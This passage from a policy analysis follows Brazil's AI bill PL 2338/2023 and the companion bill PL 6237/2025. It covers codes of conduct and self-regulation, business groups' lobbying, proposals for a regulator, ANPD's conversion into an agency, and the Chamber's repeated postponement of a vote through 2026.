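Article 40 allows companies to write codes of good practice, alone or through associations. A code can cover technical standards, security, complaints from affected people, staff education and internal supervision. Trade associations already do some related work. FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais, published a guide to the bill, *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), with chapters on rights, risk categories and governance.

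Sectoral regulators approve codes of conduct in their own fields and must inform ANPD. They also follow ANPD's general rules for reviewing, publishing and updating codes. ANPD approves codes for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use for many different tasks. No body has an explicit duty to approve codes for businesses without a sectoral regulator, such as shoe shops, but ANPD could presumably do so as residual regulator.

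A company that voluntarily follows a code of conduct may receive credit for good faith, and the authorities must take this into account when they decide on penalties. Developers of general-purpose and generative systems that pose a systemic risk can also use a code to show that they meet the law's requirements.

The rule on good faith has a weakness, because it does not clearly limit the credit to approved codes. A group of companies could sign an undemanding code of its own and cite it when a regulator opened a case. The regulator could give such a code very little weight, and several of the other factors depend on what the company did. But it would be easy to limit the credit to approved codes that the company has followed.

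Article 41 also lets companies form a private non-profit body to regulate themselves. The body could set technical criteria, adapt the law's governance requirements to its members' circumstances and adopt international certification models. It could also receive reports of risks from anyone and set criteria for asking the authorities to intervene urgently. Article 41 does not require the state to approve the body, but the body's standards must comply with the law and the SIA's binding rules.

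Competition law also applies, because companies that meet to agree on standards might use the meetings to keep out rivals or share commercial secrets. The text forbids members to exchange competitively sensitive information or restrict competition, which is sensible, especially since the same article lets them coordinate their conduct.

### The hearing on self-regulation

The committee devoted its hearing of 4 September 2024 to self-regulation and good practice. The five speakers were Prado and representatives of CNI, CIPL, ITS Rio and the American technology trade association ITI. Neither Brasscom nor the software association ABES spoke.

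Most of the hearing was about subjects other than the one in its title. Courtney Lang of ITI wanted a narrower definition of high risk, Prado discussed copyright and paperwork, and Lemos discussed industrial policy. Reisman asked for clear rules on codes of good practice and for regulators to treat such codes as a sign of good faith, and the December text includes a rule of this kind.

Dias made the fullest case. She wanted the bill to provide more explicitly for "regulated self-regulation", in which companies would tell the regulator about new uses of AI, the regulator would tell them its concerns, and they would then adjust the rules together, case by case. She argued that AI changes too quickly, sometimes from week to week, for a statute to keep up, and that the right rules depend on the use, the industry and the size of the company.

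Danielly, a member of the public from Rondônia, had sent in a question about how the bill would make sure that self-regulation worked. Dias replied that the regulator would be much closer to the uses of AI and could fight abuses better than a rigid law could. This is plausible when the regulator has enough staff and the company reports its problems. But the company chooses what to report, and the people its system harms may not be consulted. Dias's answer gave no example of an industry body that had disciplined a member.

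### What Brasscom had wanted

By December the text contained much of what Brasscom had asked for in 2022. Companies could write codes of conduct, adopt international standards and seek certification from independent bodies accredited by the authorities. Those that took governance seriously could receive lighter penalties. Gomes described the November version as "more ex-post" regulation, which was close to Brasscom's preference for waiting for evidence of a problem.

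Gomes also removed the requirement for companies to appoint a person in charge of AI governance, so that they could organise themselves as they liked. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) still supported the November text. The group regretted the loss of protections for workers and worried about pressure from powerful industries, but thought the text still sought to balance innovation and rights.

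The Senate text differs from Brasscom's plan mainly in that the state can still intervene when self-regulation fails. Brasscom wanted industry codes and standards to set the details of impact assessments, but the Senate text lets ANPD and the sectoral regulators set them. A company that follows its own code can still face an audit, a fine or a suspension.

However, the text requires less of companies on preliminary assessments than Brasscom had been willing to accept. In September, Prado objected to the compulsory assessment carried over from the 2023 bill. He argued that nearly all software would soon contain AI, and that companies would have to document every program they used and keep the records for five years. In November, Gomes made the assessment voluntary except for developers of general-purpose and generative systems.

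Prado was right that formally assessing every spell-checker would waste a lot of time. But Brasscom had accepted a narrower duty, only for systems that might be high-risk, which would have exempted spell-checkers and still covered the doubtful cases. Under the December text, a company can decide that a doubtful system is low-risk without writing down why, so a regulator that later suspects a mistake may have no record to examine.

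## The dispute in the Chamber of Deputies, 2025–2026

The Chamber gave the Senate's bill to a special committee. The committee's rapporteur, deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, could propose changes to any part of the bill, including the SIA. On 10 June 2025, Brasscom spoke at the committee's hearing on AI concepts and regulatory models. The committee had sent the speakers five questions, including which regulatory models would suit Brazil.

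In a few lines of its slides for the hearing, *Conceitos de IA e Modelos de Regulação* (2025), Brasscom asked Congress to respect existing laws and the decentralised rules of existing agencies. It wrote that implementation should be sectoral and follow the guidelines of the future AI law. It also wanted Brazil to look beyond Europe, to Japan, India and South Korea.

Brasscom had already accepted a law for high-risk systems in 2022, so accepting a general AI law was a smaller change than it may seem. It is more striking that the slides repeat neither its 2022 demand that there be no central agency nor its proposal for an advisory council. They also don't mention ANPD or the SIA, although the bill the Senate had passed six months earlier included both.

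The wording on the slides fits the Senate text, but it fits equally well with a system in which each agency applies the law directly and ANPD deals only with personal data. Brasscom may have come to accept a coordinator, or it may still have opposed one and thought that "sectoral" made this clear enough. The slides may not include everything the speaker said, and no transcript of the talk has turned up. As in 2022, Brasscom did not say who would regulate AI in a business without a regulator, such as a shoe shop.

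Brasscom's foreign examples don't settle the matter either, because the countries do not share a model of the regulator. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024 and put a ministry in charge of it. Japan's law of May 2025 has no fines, and India had no general AI law. All three have lighter rules than the European Union, which is probably why Brasscom chose them.

Most of the other slides were about promoting AI through tax incentives, data centres, training and open public data. Brasscom also asked the committee to consider how likely a risk is before classifying hypothetical uses, and warned against rigid rules that could become obsolete. This was a shorter version of its 2022 argument against regulating in advance.

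### What other business groups wanted

Other business groups said more about the regulator than Brasscom did. On behalf of the industry confederation CNI, Pontes (2025) proposed in *Considerações competitividade e ecossistema* that a central authority only coordinate, while sectoral bodies write the technical rules and inspect companies. Besides its demand about duplicate sanctions, CNI wanted sectoral rules to prevail over general ones.

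The last of these demands would change the Senate's design the most. It would let any regulator replace ANPD's general rules in its own field, so in practice ANPD would write rules only for activities without a regulator.

CNI's own examples show a problem with this proposal. To show that AI cuts across industries, Pontes used pictures of driver-drowsiness detection, mining trucks, driver assistance and factory vehicles. A company that sells one drowsiness detector for both lorries and mining trucks could face two regulators with incompatible tests. CNI wanted to avoid such conflicts, but a coordinator can do little to prevent them if sectoral regulators can override its rules whenever they disagree.

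The insurers' confederation, CNseg, concentrated on the list of high-risk uses. Carvalhal, in *Projeto de Lei nº 2338/2023*, proposed that the SIA should only be able to suggest changes to the list, because the law already contains one. This would give insurers more certainty, since no regulator could add to their duties without Congress. But Congress, which has been working on this bill since 2023, would have to amend the law for every new kind of high-risk system. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the complaint that rigid rules become obsolete.

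CNseg also wanted the definition of a regulatory sandbox to say that sectoral authorities set its conditions. It was trying to guarantee these authorities a role in sandboxes, but taken literally, the wording would stop ANPD from opening one for businesses that have no sectoral regulator.

Conexis, which represents telecommunications companies, was the most open about the gap in a purely sectoral system. Ferrari (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial*, asked Congress to avoid overlapping powers and "regulatory asymmetry", but added that somebody had to enforce the law on applications outside regulated markets. Telephone operators have an interest in this because they answer to Anatel, while many of the companies whose applications run over their networks have no comparable regulator. Ferrari did not name an enforcer, but the Senate's choice of ANPD as residual regulator would meet the request.

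### Ministries instead of ANPD

The AI researcher Dora Kaufman proposed a much more complete alternative. She wanted a law that set out principles, and she named thirteen existing bodies, from the water agency to the Central Bank, that should apply it in their own fields. In fields without an agency, a ministry would regulate AI with its own dedicated staff. The SIA would harmonise sectoral rules and share good practice. Its members would elect one of themselves to coordinate it for two years, and then another would take over.

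Kaufman objected to ANPD, arguing that its expertise is in personal data, which most uses of AI don't involve. ANPD's Lucas Borges de Carvalho had told the Senate in 2023 that most high-risk uses do involve it. Both claims can be true, because a great many AI systems, such as cameras that find cracks in a factory's products, need no personal data. High-risk uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and medical diagnosis all need it.

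The bill's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, so Carvalho's claim is more relevant to the choice of regulator. Kaufman's claim also holds for some high-risk systems. The Senate's list includes safety devices in water and electricity networks, and ANPD has no special knowledge of these. But in those cases the Senate text already leaves most of the work to the sectoral regulator.

Kaufman's plan at least covers the shoe shop, because the Ministry of Labour could regulate its hiring program. The ministry also knows more about recruitment than ANPD does. But several ministries would each need their own team of inspectors and technical experts, whereas the Senate text needs only one such team for all unregulated businesses. The president can also dismiss ministers at will, so a company or a rejected applicant might reasonably worry about political pressure. Kaufman did make capacity-building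 a precondition, and wanted Congress to be able to hold the ministries and agencies to account.

### The case for a dedicated coordinator

Data Privacy Brasil, which had supported the Senate bill, commissioned a legal opinion on the SIA from the law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma. In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, Palma (2025) agreed with much of what Brasscom had said in 2022. She thought a "super agency" for AI would be completely unworkable, because no single body could have the knowledge or budget to regulate uses as different as monitoring dams, analysing medical tests and controlling motorway traffic. She also thought companies might capture such an agency and make it serve their industry, and that sectoral regulators are closer to their markets and notice changes sooner.

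But Palma thought a system with many regulators works only if one authority is dedicated to coordinating them. Palma thought this authority should have no hierarchical power over the others. It should write binding general rules that secure the same minimum rights and procedures everywhere, regulate activities that have no regulator, and take urgent measures when AI threatens people's rights. It should deal with the details of particular industries only in exceptional cases.

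CNI would accept the coordinator but not the binding rules, so the disagreement is about who sets the minimum. If ANPD wanted every rejected applicant for a loan or a job to get an explanation within fifteen days, and the Central Bank preferred sixty, the Senate text would apply ANPD's deadline to banks too, while CNI's proposal would let the Central Bank's prevail. Congress could write the deadline into the law, but it can't do this for every procedure, and business groups have asked for a flexible law. Palma has the better argument on this point, because if people are to have the same minimum rights in every industry, somebody has to be able to set them over a regulator's objection.

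She also suggested that the regulators reduce conflicts with one another by publishing a single agenda of the AI rules they were preparing, taking some decisions jointly, and setting procedures for resolving disputes. The agenda would be easy to produce, and a company could see, before either regulator had finished, that ANPD and Anvisa were both working on rules for the same test. The dispute procedures matter more, because under the Senate text no member of the SIA can end a disagreement.

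### Why the government sent a second bill

On 8 December 2025, President Lula's government sent Congress a separate bill on the SIA, PL 6237/2025, mainly because the constitution allows only the president to propose laws that create or reorganise bodies of the federal executive. If a member of Congress proposes such a law, courts can strike it down for "defect of initiative" (*vício de iniciativa*), even if the president has signed it.

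PL 2338/2023 had this problem because Pacheco, a senator, had introduced it, and the Senate had then added two new councils and a long list of duties for ANPD. A company that ANPD fined could have argued in court that ANPD had never validly received the power to fine it. The internet steering committee wrote in a technical note (CGI.br, 2026) that the government had presented its own bill to avoid a defect of initiative. The ministers who proposed that bill were less direct. In their memorandum, which Marques Junior (2025) circulated with the bill at the lawyers' institute IAB, they called it "necessary and timely" for the executive to propose how it should organise itself.

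PL 6237 can't replace PL 2338. It creates regulators and gives them powers, but has almost none of the rights and duties they would enforce, and no list of fines. For example, it requires ANPD to write rules on impact assessments, but the duty to carry out an assessment is in PL 2338. If Congress passed only PL 2338, the regulators would have plenty to enforce, but the SIA would remain open to challenge.

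### A council of ministries

The government's bill also changed the design by putting a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) at the head of the SIA. The council would consist of the heads of ANPD and up to five ministries.

| | Senate text (PL 2338/2023) | Government bill (PL 6237/2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the system | ANPD coordinates, without hierarchical power | The CBIA supervises national AI policy |
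| General rules | ANPD | ANPD, which also implements the CBIA's guidelines |
| New high-risk uses | Sectoral regulators decide, with general guidance from ANPD | Sectoral regulators decide, or ANPD where there is none; the CBIA can demand a review |
| Audits | ANPD can audit high-risk systems | The sectoral regulator audits, or ANPD where there is none |
| Activities without a regulator | ANPD, for economic activities | ANPD, for economic and social activities |
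| Place for business on CRIA | No guarantee | Yes, alongside civil society |

The CBIA would approve strategic guidelines for regulating AI, and ANPD and the sectoral regulators would implement them. The CBIA would also set guidelines for coordinating the sectoral regulators' powers. Before approving guidelines, it would have to consult the other members of the SIA, but their opinions would not bind it. The bill does not let the CBIA punish a company or decide an individual case.

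This partly answers Rodrigo Ferreira, who told the Senate in 2023 that coordination was a job for elected government. Decisions about how much risk to accept in exchange for economic growth are political, and voters can punish a government for them more easily than they can punish an agency. However, ministries also buy and use AI systems, and some promote the industry. The same council would set both economic development policy and guidelines for protecting rights. The bill leaves the council's creation to a later regulation and doesn't specify its voting rules, but ministries could outnumber ANPD by five to one.

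The government's bill would give sectoral regulators more freedom from ANPD, but both would have less freedom from the ministries. It lets sectoral regulators conduct audits and order reclassification, and gives ANPD these powers only when it acts as residual regulator. If ANPD suspected that a bank's credit model was discriminating, it could not audit the model itself, though it probably could under the Senate text. It would have to use its data protection powers or investigate jointly with the Central Bank.

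Gomes had refused to give business seats in the SIA, but under the government's bill CRIA would include representatives of companies, civil society and people affected by AI. This would make CRIA more like the advisory council that Brasscom proposed in 2022, though without equal representation for each group.

Sectoral regulation can also be demanding. Under another clause, sectoral regulators could require a company to appoint a qualified technical expert before it puts a high-risk system on the market. The regulators Brasscom prefers could then bring back something like the AI governance post that Gomes had removed from the Senate text, industry by industry.

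CGI.br welcomed both bills because they would spread regulation among several bodies. It observed that the CBIA would be the highest authority and that ANPD would keep its general rules and residual role, but did not discuss the consequences for ANPD's independence. It devoted most of its note to arguing that it should have a seat on CRIA. No statement by Brasscom on PL 6237/2025 has turned up.

### ANPD becomes an agency

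In September 2025, after ANPD had asked the Senate for the job, the government turned it from an "authority" into a regulatory agency with the same initials and the same legal form as Anatel and Anvisa. Under the Regulatory Agencies Law of 2019, an agency has no hierarchical superior and makes its own decisions. Its directors serve fixed terms, so the president cannot dismiss them over an unwelcome ruling. ANPD's directors already had fixed terms, so the change strengthened its existing independence.

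The CBIA could weaken this independence. Five ministries could approve a guideline that made cases against companies less likely, although a minister could not order ANPD to drop a particular case. It is unclear how far the guidelines would bind ANPD, because the bill requires ANPD to implement them but sets no consequence for refusing. ANPD could also cite the 2019 law to defend a refusal.

The change may matter more for ANPD's capacity. The government also created 200 specialist posts for the new agency, which had depended on borrowed staff. Permanent staff can build up expertise without another ministry calling them back. But the agency first has to fill the posts, and in the same month a law on protecting children online gave it a large new task. The AI bill would add a third area of work, including overseeing AI in every business that has no regulator of its own.

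ANPD's new status also affects its dealings with other agencies. Data Privacy Brasil asked Palma whether Congress should amend the 2019 law to strengthen ANPD's coordinating role, as it had done for competition, consumer and environmental authorities. She proposed amending both that law and PL 2338. This would be useful because an agency's own founding law may otherwise contain nothing about working with ANPD.

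### The vote that did not come

In June 2026 the Chamber seemed close to a decision. Ribeiro argued for a "living law" at a forum in Lisbon, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). A few days later the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he would work for a committee vote by 9 June and a full Chamber vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026).

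On 9 June, Motta ruled out a vote that week. According to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026), Ribeiro had not finished his report, other bills were blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Any changes the Chamber made would go back to the Senate, where senators could restore their own version if, for instance, Ribeiro put a council of ministries above ANPD.

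By mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) reported. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, during his campaign (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026). No draft of his report has turned up, so it is unclear whether he would keep the Senate's version of the SIA, adopt the government's, or weaken ANPD as CNI had asked.

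In August, the Chamber's communications committee approved another AI bill, PL 2668/2025, which still had to go through three more committees before a vote of the full Chamber. According to GDA's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no ‘existencial’*, an O Globo article from September 2026, this bill makes ANPD the main regulator of AI and lets it set the criteria for compulsory audits of high-risk systems. This design is closer than the Senate's SIA to the central regulator Brasscom opposed in 2022. The bill was much further from becoming law than PL 2338, which had already passed one house, but the committee's approval shows that some deputies were willing to give ANPD a larger role.

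On 1 October PL 2338 was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On 2 December Motta announced a push to speed up voting before the recess. According to Jornal de Brasília's *Hugo Motta anuncia esforço para acelerar votações na Câmara* (2026), the push was likely to unblock bills on the budget and on regulating big technology companies. It is unclear whether these include the AI bill, and no report of a vote on it had appeared by 5 December.
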